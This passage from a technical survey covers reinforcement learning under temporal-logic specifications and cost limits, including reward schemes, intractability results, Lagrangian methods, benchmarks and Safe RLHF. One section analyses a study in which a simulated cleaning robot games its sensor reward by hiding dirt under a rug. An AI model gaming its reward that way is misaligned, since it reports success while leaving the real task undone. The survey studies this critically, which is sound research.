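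A correct scheme must give the same total reward to every run that passes infinitely many accepting transitions, however slowly. Hahn's group does this by adding a target state to the product and turning the problem into reaching it. Each accepting transition leads to the target with a small probability $1-\zeta$, ending the run with a reward of 1. With probability $\zeta$ the run continues as before. A run that passes exactly $n$ accepting transitions reaches the target with probability $1-\zeta^{n}$, and a run that passes infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. In the example above, the scores become 0.9 and 1, which ranks the two strategies correctly.

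Bozkurt and colleagues achieve much the same by discounting. An accepting transition gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and multiplies all later rewards by $\gamma_B$. Any other transition gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by $\gamma$, which must be much closer to 1. Time spent between accepting transitions then barely reduces the total reward. Hahn and colleagues proved that this kind of discounting is closely related to the target state, because ending a run with probability $1-\zeta$ has the same effect on expected reward as multiplying all later rewards by $\zeta$.

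| Scheme | What an accepting transition does | Highest reward means highest chance of satisfying the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | Pays 1, ordinary discounting | Not in general |
| Target state (Hahn and colleagues) | Ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and pays 1 if it does | Yes, if ζ is close enough to 1 |
| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | Pays 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B | Yes, if γ is close enough to 1 and γ_B is suitably further away |

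To compare the schemes, Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning 207,900 times on eleven small problems, using more than 100 days of processor time. On most problems, the target state and the biased discount performed similarly. On the hardest, a grid with random gusts of wind, the fastest successful settings took 52 seconds with the target state and about 4 seconds with the discount, which gives rewards earlier and with less variation. A third variant kept the target state but gave a reward of 1 for every accepting transition on the way. This variant is correct in theory, but with it Q-learning overestimated the best achievable score by a factor of up to about 3.5.

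On the two-strategy example, the simple count yielded the right strategy, even though the wrong one earns more reward. This happened because Q-learning had not converged, so the learner had not found the higher-reward strategy. A good experimental result is therefore weak evidence that a reward scheme is sound.

### How close is close enough

Suppose an agent can take a route that satisfies the specification with probability 0.8, or enter a loop. Each lap of the loop passes one accepting transition, and afterwards the loop breaks down for good with probability $\varepsilon$. Sooner or later it will break down, so the loop satisfies the specification with probability 0. But the agent may reach the target state first, and the probability of that is

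$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.99$ and a breakdown in one lap out of a hundred, this is about 0.50, and the agent correctly takes the other route. With a breakdown in one lap out of a thousand, it is about 0.91, and the agent enters the loop. Raising $\zeta$ to 0.999 corrects the second case, but a breakdown rate of one in ten thousand brings the score back to 0.91. Each environment has some sufficiently high value of $\zeta$, but no single value works for all of them. Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the same is true of the two-discount scheme, and that in practice people pick a large default.

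When some strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1, any $\zeta$ strictly between 0 and 1 is correct, because only such strategies are certain to reach the target. The learner may still have to distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 0.91. A very high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. At $\zeta = 0.999$, a run passes a thousand accepting transitions on average before it receives any.

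Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to quantify "close enough". They give each accepting state a reward of at most $U$. The discount factor is one minus that reward in accepting states and $\gamma$ everywhere else. They set $U = 1/C$, where $C$ is roughly the number of accepting states a run is expected to visit before it fails permanently, and derive $\gamma$ from similar counts. When the number of states $|S|$ and the smallest non-zero transition probability $p_{\min}$ are known, they propose $|S|/p_{\min}$ as an upper bound on $C$.

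The proposed bound on the number of visits is too low for some environments. For example, a robot might be in a corridor of ten icy tiles, with a charger on the first tile and a pit beyond the tenth. From each tile, it slides back to the charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise slides one tile further. It has to slide forward ten times in a row to fall in, so it visits the charger an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times first. With eleven states and a smallest probability of 1/2, the proposed bound is 22. A learner that uses this bound to set its parameters would score the corridor at about 0.9 for "keep returning to the charger", although the robot is certain to end up in the pit. The number of visits can grow exponentially with the number of states, and a safe choice of parameters has to allow for that.

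Much looser parameters sufficed in the experiments. One environment was an 8-by-8 frozen lake where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The agent had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. Shao and Kwiatkowska used $U = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and two of their three methods converged to the best strategy after about 150,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs. Three earlier methods, including those of Hahn's group and of Bozkurt and colleagues, had barely begun to converge after 1,200,000 steps. Most of the gain came from reusing experience. After each real move, the program worked out what would have happened had the automaton been in each of its other states, and learned from those imagined moves too. On a different task, learning failed when they raised $U$ to 0.5 or lowered $\gamma$ to 0.9, while more cautious values did no harm.

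### What finite experience cannot settle

The right parameters depend on unknown probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for most formulas, an algorithm that estimates these probabilities first can't give a guarantee after any number of steps fixed in advance.

In the standard guarantee they had in mind, the user chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$. The algorithm must output a strategy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and it must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every environment. The number of sampled moves it uses can depend only on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and can grow no faster than a polynomial in them. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee exist for discounted reward.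 For LTL, Yang and colleagues showed that one exists if and only if the formula is finitary, which means that, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but F *goal* and G ¬*crash* are not.

The reason fits into three states. A robot stands in a hall with two levers. One lever opens the door to the goal with probability $p$ per pull, and the other opens a trapdoor with probability $p$ per pull. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can pull again. If it always pulls the right lever it reaches the goal with probability 1, and if it always pulls the wrong one, with probability 0. Until something opens, the levers look identical, and the robot can only guess. To be right with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

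$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

pulls. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is 16 pulls if $p$ is 0.1, 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The environment has three states and two actions throughout, so no budget based on those numbers is enough for every $p$.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 pulls and $p$ is one in a million, even the right lever succeeds with a probability of about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting acts like a soft deadline. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learner can pull the wrong lever forever and still be within 0.0001 of the best discounted score, although its probability of ever reaching the goal is 0 instead of 1. A finite-sample guarantee for the discounted reward therefore doesn't carry over to the formula from which the designer derived that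 reward.

The same hall defeats G ¬*trapdoor*, because a long record without a violation doesn't show that the robot is pulling the safe lever.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on this environment, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. In every case, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal strategy rose as $p$ fell. Under the theorem, an algorithm can still converge to the best strategy in the limit, but the user has no way to know when to stop. Some knowledge of the environment can solve this problem. For example, if the user knows that $p$ is at least 0.001, then 4,603 pulls of one lever are enough for a 99% chance of seeing something open.

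### Rewards that cannot exist

Yang and colleagues' theorem limits what a learner can achieve with a finite number of samples. Alur and colleagues set that limit aside and supposed that learning always found the strategy with the highest reward. They asked whether a designer who doesn't know the probabilities could then write down a reward whose best strategy is always the best for the specification.

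Maximising discounted reward can fail to maximise the probability of satisfying a specification, even one as simple as F *goal*. Suppose a robot can jump to the goal, which works with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves it stuck, or wait by a door that opens with probability 0.001 per step. Waiting gets it there with probability 1, after a thousand steps on average. If the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99, jumping scores about 0.95 and waiting about 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.99999 lifts the score for waiting to about 0.99, but jumping would score higher again if the door opened with probability one in a million per step.

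The proof extends this to all discounted rewards, including those that depend on the whole history. In an environment where the jump always works and the door never opens, a suitable reward must score jumping strictly higher than waiting. If the door instead opens extremely rarely, the score for waiting hardly changes, because discounting shrinks everything that happens after it opens. If the jump also has a tiny chance of failing, its score hardly changes either. Jumping still scores higher, but waiting is now the only strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1. Alur and colleagues note that the same argument works for safety specifications.

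Average reward removes this obstacle. If the reward is 0 at each step before the robot reaches the goal and 1 at each step afterwards, the expected long-run average equals the probability of reaching the goal, however long the robot takes. For G ¬*crash*, the reward is 1 at each step until the first crash and 0 from then on. Both rewards depend on the past, so they need a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the labels of a run and outputs a reward at each step.

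Goals that must be met repeatedly are harder to encode as rewards. Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. The first has a 0.9 chance of leading to a room where the robot is always at a charger, and otherwise the robot breaks. The second is a loop of 1,000 cells with one charger, which satisfies G F *charger* (visit a charger infinitely often) with certainty. A reward machine that gives 1 per visit yields an average reward per step of 0.9 on the first route and 0.001 on the loop, so maximising average reward means taking the riskier route. The machine could instead keep giving 1 for 999 steps after each visit, but a loop of a million cells would then average only 0.001. Alur and colleagues proved that every finite reward machine for this formula fails in some environment if the designer must choose the machine without knowing the environment.

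A designer who knows which moves are possible can avoid this problem without knowing how likely they are. The designer computes all the product states from which some strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1, together with one such strategy. The reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is in one of those states and follows that strategy, and 0 for any other step. A robot on the long loop earns 1 at every step. An agent that stayed in these states but avoided the charger would have to keep departing from the strategy at some minimum rate, which would lower its average reward. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification. In 2024 Le and colleagues published a general translation from omega-regular specifications to average reward.

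In the version just described, the designer solves much of the problem before learning starts. The learner then has to find the best way to reach the states from which success is certain. Yang and colleagues' hall of levers still rules out a guarantee after a fixed number of samples, because the limit comes from the specification and applies to every way of rewarding it.

In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues assume instead that the agent learns over a single lifetime without resets, in an environment where it can get from any state to any other. They consider specifications that no finite beginning can spoil, such as G F *charger*. Rewarding frequent success does no harm in this setting, because no mistake is permanent. An agent that maximises how often it succeeds will also go on succeeding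 for ever, and it never has to choose between a quick but risky route and a certain one. The automaton can reintroduce permanent mistakes, for instance if the agent makes a commitment that it then breaks. Kazemi and colleagues therefore alter the specification and the reward machine so that the agent can also recover in the product.

Average reward is also fragile in a way that discounted reward isn't. Suppose a robot on a ledge can stand still, which is perfectly safe, or jump, which is always fatal. If both probabilities change by one in a million, the robot has that chance of slipping at each step it stands still, and that chance of surviving a jump. Standing still for ever is now certain to end in a slip, so the robot's best strategy is to jump at once. A learner whose estimates are off by one in a million could therefore choose certain death over perfect safety. Alur and colleagues use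 an example of this form to show that no translation from safety specifications to discounted reward can be robust, meaning that nearly optimal behaviour for the reward is always nearly optimal for the specification. This holds even if the designer can add states to the environment, as the target-state scheme does.

### When the agent also has a job to do

So far the reward has represented only the specification. A delivery robot also has to be quick, which requires a second reward. The obvious way to combine the two is to add $f$ times the specification reward to the performance reward, but this brings back the problem of the bonus. If strategies can differ by up to $d$ in performance, and the strategy most likely to satisfy the specification is $\Delta$ more likely to do so than the next best, then $f$ has to exceed about $d/\Delta$. With performance rewards between 0 and 10 per step and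 a discount factor of 0.9, $d$ can be 100. If the best strategy always satisfies the specification and the next best does so 99.9% of the time, $f$ has to be above 100,000.

Often the designer doesn't want to trade the specification off against performance at all. A lexicographic order expresses this by ranking strategies by their probability of satisfying the specification and using performance only to break ties. The omega-regular reward machine of Hahn and colleagues encodes this order in a single reward machine by also marking some transitions as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then maximise the discounted sum of the rewards that the machine outputs.

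Their learning method handles the two-state game, where no winning strategy is best, by splitting the run into two phases. In the first phase the agent collects performance rewards, and after each step it moves to the second phase with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. The first phase is still going after $k$ steps with probability $\lambda^{k}$, so this reproduces ordinary discounting. In the second phase the agent gets no performance rewards, but it receives $f$ if it reaches a target state of the kind described above. A memoryless strategy for each phase is enough. In the two-state game, the robot learns to stay in $s_0$ during the first phase and to leave in the second.

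The real environment has no phases, so the designer picks a time to switch from the first strategy to the second. The designer can choose or change this time after training without any further learning.

The weight $f$ still has to be large enough. In the version of the game where each step in $s_0$ carries a 1% chance that the way to $s_1$ closes for good, staying throughout the first phase earns 100 on average and leaves the way open with a probability of about 0.908, for a total of $100 + 0.908f$. Leaving at once earns $10 + f$. The robot makes the choice that is best under the lexicographic order only if $f$ is above about 981. If the chance of closure is one in a million, $f$ has to exceed about nine million. Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient value exists for every environment, but their formula for it contains satisfaction probabilities that the agent has yet to learn.

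In their experiments, values of $f$ between 10 and 500 were enough. The largest problems were versions of the office with the dangling wire. For the patrol, the product had 876 states, and Q-learning took 350,000 episodes and 165 seconds to find the strategy that goes the long way round. In another version, the robot had to deliver both mail and coffee. The specification required the deliveries, and the reward encouraged fetching the mail first so that the coffee wouldn't get cold. Learning took 77 seconds on 1,248 states. Hahn and colleagues had the full model of every environment, so after training they could check each learned strategy's value against an exact calculation. Without a model, nobody could have confirmed that $f = 10$ was large enough for the patrol.

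The robot was also trained in simulation, which matters because Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if it keeps trying every action in every state, including harmful ones. The robot learned to avoid the wire by trying to fix it, and one attempt in five disabled the robot. A reward can make the final strategy satisfy the specification, but it doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning.

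## Limiting violations in expectation

To choose a penalty that reliably prevents crashes, a designer has to know how likely crashes are. It is often easier to decide how many crashes would be acceptable and let the learning program find the penalty. A constrained Markov decision process puts the problem in this form. It is an MDP in which the agent receives a cost at each step as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

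$$\max_{\sigma} J(\sigma) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} C_{k+1}\Big] \le d.$$

Here $C_{k+1}$ is the cost of move $k+1$. For example, a crash might cost 1 and everything else 0. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) allow several costs, each with its own limit. They note that linear programming finds the best strategy if the MDP is finite and known, and that under mild conditions some memoryless strategy is optimal. However, that strategy may have to randomise, which is never necessary when maximising a single reward in a finite MDP.

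### An allowance for crashes

In the gamble described earlier, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 8 and a risky route worth 12, or −8 if it crashes, which happens one time in ten. Suppose the designer accepts crashes on up to 5% of trips. A robot that takes the risky route with probability $q$ earns $8 + 2q$ on average and crashes with probability $0.1q$. The limit allows any $q$ up to 1/2, and the reward rises with $q$, so the best strategy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip. This earns 9 on average, with crashes on 5% of trips.

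No fixed penalty for crashing produces this strategy. If the designer subtracts an extra $\lambda$ for each crash, the expected reward becomes

$$8 + (2 - 0.1\lambda)\,q.$$

When $\lambda$ is below 20, the bracket is positive and the robot does best by always taking the risky route. When $\lambda$ is above 20, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 20, every $q$ scores 8, so the robot has no reason to settle on one half. (A large penalty on the amount by which the average crash rate exceeds 5% would work, but that amount depends on the whole strategy, so the designer can't pay it out crash by crash.)

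Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump in simulation. A four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay within a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it heavily violated the safety constraint, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method searches for the penalty while the agent learns. It starts with some penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost, often zero, and the agent trains for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The program then measures the average cost over recent runs and updates the penalty:

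$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\sigma) - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises if the agent exceeded the limit and falls if it stayed below, and training continues with the new value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, as a learned price of violation.

To see why this might work, consider the quantity

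$$L(\sigma, \lambda) = J(\sigma) - \lambda\,(J_C(\sigma) - d).$$

For a strategy within the limit, the second term never lowers the score. So for any penalty $\lambda$, the highest achievable $L$ is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. The method is to find the penalty that gives the lowest bound. In the gamble, the bound is $10 - 0.05\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 20$ and $8 + 0.05\lambda$ after that. Its lowest value is 9, which equals the reward the coin-tossing robot earns.

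The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some strategy stays strictly below the limit. Their proof relies on mixing strategies. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof about reward hacking, reward and cost are linear in how often a strategy takes each action, and for any two strategies there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. With a limit halfway between two others, the agent can therefore earn at least the average of the best rewards under those two. This makes the best reward a concave function of the limit, which is enough to close the gap. Without mixing, a gap can remain. A robot that makes a single trip and can't toss a coin earns only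 8 within the 5% limit, while the lowest bound is still 9.

The theorem has limited practical use. Computing the bound for a given penalty requires finding the best strategy for that penalty, which Paternain and colleagues concede is intractable in general. Even the right penalty may not identify the right strategy. At $\lambda = 20$, always taking the risky route scores as highly as choosing a route by coin toss, although it leads to twice as many crashes as the limit allows.

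This is one reason the method oscillates. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 60, and the robot finds the best strategy for the current penalty in each round. At first it takes the risky route, which exceeds the limit by 0.05 and raises the penalty by 3 each round. After seven rounds the penalty is 21, so in the eighth round the robot takes the safe route and the penalty falls to 18. From then on, the robot alternates between always taking the risky route and never taking it. Over many rounds the average crash rate approaches 5% and the average reward approaches 9, but no single round produces a strategy with those figures. If training stops after the ninth round, the robot crashes on 10% of trips.

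Neural networks change more gradually than this, but the penalty still lags behind the violations it responds to. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting instability a broadly recognised challenge. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) borrowed a remedy from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Their penalty depends on the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, as well as the accumulated excess, and this reduces the swings. Researchers were still refining such controllers in 2026, for instance in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*.

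### Keeping to the limit while learning

Achiam and colleagues wanted the agent to respect the limit throughout training. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), keeps each new strategy within a small distance $\delta$ of the current one. It uses data from the current strategy to estimate how small changes would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the limit. CPO recalculates the penalty for each update instead of gradually adjusting an old value. If no nearby strategy seems to meet the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

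The estimates are approximate, so the guarantee includes an error term:

$$J_C(\sigma_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new strategy for one move and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the error term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound allows an expected cost 140 above the limit. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is more than this bound supports. They derived a stricter update that would keep to the limit every time, but its steps were too small to be practical.

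CPO did much better in their experiments than the bound suggests. In the two simplest environments, its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but didn't stay there throughout training. With the four-legged robot, it roughly satisfied the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but substantially reduced its reward.

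### A benchmark with and without limits

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained learners with PPO, a widely used algorithm that here ignored cost. Simulated robots attempted eight tasks, such as reaching goals among hazards or walking under a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. For five of the learners, the table shows the share of tasks in which the final strategy stayed within the limit. "Wins" counts the cases, out of 24, in which a learner earned the highest reward while staying within the limit.

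| Learner | How it treats cost | Within limit, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty up or down | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update, like CPO | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

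PPO exceeded the limit on every task at the hardest level. In the two cases where it won, maximising reward evidently didn't conflict with staying within the limit. PPOCost uses a fixed penalty, which worked well on most of the easy tasks but few of the hard ones. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most reliably, but often got less reward than P3O or FOCOPS.

Keeping to a limit doesn't always reduce reward much. In one episode of the easiest goal-reaching task, PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, a constrained learner that switches between raising reward and reducing constraint violations, went around most of the hazards and reached 31. But such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. On a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues changed one learning setting unrelated to safety, and the reward of three constrained learners rose from between 25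 and 34 to about 81.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports worse results for Lagrangian learners, whose cost stayed above the limit in its experiments. Part of the difference may be that *SteinGate* measured cost during training, whereas Tomilin and colleagues evaluated final strategies. Unlike *CRAX*, *SteinGate* also promotes a competing method of its own.

### What an average permits in a single run

A single run can far exceed a limit $d$ on the average cost. But if costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $d/c$ of runs can have a cost of $c$ or more. With a limit of 25, at most a quarter of runs can have a cost of 100 or more. If the cost is the number of crashes, a limit of 0.05 per trip caps the probability of crashing on a trip at 5%. That risk adds up quickly over many trips, and the coin-tossing robot has about a 0.6% chance of completing a hundred trips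 without a crash.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because the constrained MDP discounts costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash on the thirtieth move counts as only 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so a robot certain to crash on that move still satisfies a limit of 0.05. A designer can avoid this by adding up costs without discounting over a run of fixed length.

Only a limit of zero rules out violations altogether. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, gave their own method and ten existing ones this limit on several simulated robot tasks. These are some of the results for a robot that had to reach goals among many hazards:

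| Learner | Reward | Average cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

All five had a limit of zero and none came close to it, so setting a limit doesn't show that the learner has met it. The averages also don't show how the cost is distributed over episodes. SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, but TRPO-Lagrangian violated the limit less often (in 21% of episodes, against 32%) and by more (a cost of about 80 per violating episode, against about 56).

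Part of the difficulty is specific to a limit of zero. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so the Lagrangian penalty can never come back down, even if it has risen too far. Paternain and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply as stated, because it requires a strategy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no strategy has a cost below zero. In a finite MDP, the duality gap is still zero, by the duality of linear programming. For much of training, CPO reduces cost and ignores reward. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available at each update, which leaves room to improve the reward. Wagner and colleagues still recommend adding safeguards when the trained agent is deployed.

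### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Penalties on cost can also counter reward hacking if the designer knows which behaviour to penalise. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this with a simulated robot that had 40 moves to clean a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the cells that looked clean, including covered ones. The true reward, which the robot never received, was 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

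Osei first ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and reached the maximum sensor score of 24, but delivered nothing to the bin. The other took the dirt to the bin, delivering 3.6 units on average, and scored 23.9. The sensor score was therefore a very poor measure of how much dirt had reached the bin.

Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward alone. It scored 23, covering two units of dirt and delivering none. A second agent received the same reward but lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. It also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Osei calls the second agent constrained but acknowledges that it had no cost limit and that its penalty stayed at 2 throughout, so it is an example of a fixed penalty.

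The two agents trained under different conditions. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the baseline for 500. The penalised agent also learned from 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. The baseline apparently had no demonstrations, since the paper describes them only as part of the fix, but the list of settings isn't explicit about this. The demonstrations clearly mattered, because when newer data overwrote them during training in an earlier version, the agent slid back towards the baseline's behaviour. Osei doesn't report results for an agent with demonstrations but no penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Both agents trained and ran on the same single layout.

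The study's most interesting result is an exact identity. Over any episode,

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost},$$

where "proxy" is the rise in the sensor score, "true" is the number of units delivered, and "cost" is the number of units covered or still in the robot's possession at the end. Any unit that stops looking dirty adds 1 to the left side, and it must have ended up in the bin, under a rug or with the robot.

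For the penalised agent, Osei reports 3 = 2 + 1. The agent covered nothing, so it must have been carrying one unit at the end, which contradicts the paper's statement that it abandoned none. Discounting may explain why it was still carrying a unit. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, and with the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 moves away is worth less than 1. For the baseline, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2. But 20 cells look clean at the start, so a final score of 23 is a rise of 3, and at least one of the baseline's figures must be wrong.

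With a hard cap of $K$ on the cost, the identity would guarantee that the number of units delivered in every episode is at least the rise in the sensor score minus $K$. For example, if a designer removed the option of covering dirt, $K$ would be 1, because the robot can carry only one unit. A rise of 3 would then mean that the robot had delivered at least two units. Osei didn't test such a cap. The cap also wouldn't make the robot clean anything, since a robot that leaves all the dirt where it is would satisfy the bound with no rise in the score and no units delivered.

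The guarantee also requires the designer to detect every way of gaming the sensor. A designer who can count covered and abandoned units could subtract them from the sensor's total to get the true reward and train the agent directly on that.

### Language models with a learned cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores higher. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model should give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

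They originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and set the penalty with the Lagrangian method. This is weaker than a limit on crashes, since a negative cost can offset a positive one. If ninety-nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful.

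Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human judges labelled 53.08% of its answers harmful before the training and 2.45% after, and also found the later answers more helpful. They also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones did less well than the adjusted penalty. The method worked on average, but about one answer in forty was still harmful.

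The cost model makes mistakes. On test data, it correctly distinguished safe from unsafe answers 95.62% of the time in the first round, but only about 85% in the later two. From the second round on, the training prompts included attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the responses to these may have been harder to classify. If the cost model rates a harmful answer as harmless, the answer doesn't raise the penalty, and training may even encourage similar ones. It therefore matters that the 2.45% figure comes from human judges rather than the cost model.

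Later work has changed parts of this method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also process images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero, so harmless answers can't make up for a harmful one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. The paper also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. If a learned model measures the cost, such a guarantee can account for chance variation in the sample of answers, but not for harm that the cost model fails to detect.

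## Solving the game first and learning among the winning strategies

The methods described so far leave every action available to the agent and use rewards, penalties or limits to steer it away from the forbidden ones. Wen and colleagues instead use a program to find and delete the moves that could lead to a violation before any learning starts. The agent then learns by trial and error in the remaining game, where none of its choices can break the specification. The designer has to know which moves are possible in each state but doesn't need to know the reward, which may come from a human operator whose preferences only become clear once the robot is running.

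The first stage computes a permissive strategy. An ordinary strategy picks one action at each point, whereas a permissive one can leave the agent several winning actions to choose from. The idea goes back to *Permissive strategies* (2002), in which Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz looked for controllers that restrict behaviour as little as possible. If a temporary fault rules out one action, such a controller can take another instead of waiting, and engineers can refine it later without starting again. They define a winning strategy as permissive if it allows every run of every memoryless winning strategy. Wen and colleagues call it maximally permissive if it allows every run of every winning strategy, including those with memory.

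### A braking game worked by hand

For a safety specification, the maximally permissive strategy comes from the winning region. A small game illustrates the computation. A car drives towards a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead, from 0 to 9, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per turn, which gives 40 states besides the crash. On each turn the driver picks a new speed that differs from the old one by at most 1, and the car moves that many cells. The road is icy, so a moving car may slide one cell further, and the driver can't predict whether it will. The specification is that the car never hits the wall.

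The computation works backwards from the crash. In each round, it marks every state in which each speed available to the driver could lead to a crash or to a state marked earlier.

- **Round 1.** At speed 2, the driver can slow down to 1 at best, and the car may then move two cells, so 0 or 1 free cells are too few. At speed 3, the driver can slow down to 2, and the car may move three cells, so 0, 1 or 2 free cells are too few. This marks five states.
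- **Round 2.** At speed 3 with 4 free cells, slowing down to 2 avoids an immediate crash. But if the car slides, it ends up at speed 2 with 1 free cell, which is a marked state. Keeping to speed 3 is no better. The same goes for speed 3 with 3 free cells, so this round marks two more states.
- **Round 3.** Every remaining state has a speed that is safe whether or not the car slides. Nothing changes, and the computation stops.

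The 33 unmarked states are the winning region. The program now keeps only those actions whose every outcome stays inside it, which gives a simple rule:

| New speed | Furthest the car can move | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |

Without the second round, the rule would let the driver pick speed 3 with only 7 free cells. The car would still be three or four cells from the wall after that turn, but it could crash two turns later however hard the driver braked.

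### Why deleting these moves costs no reward

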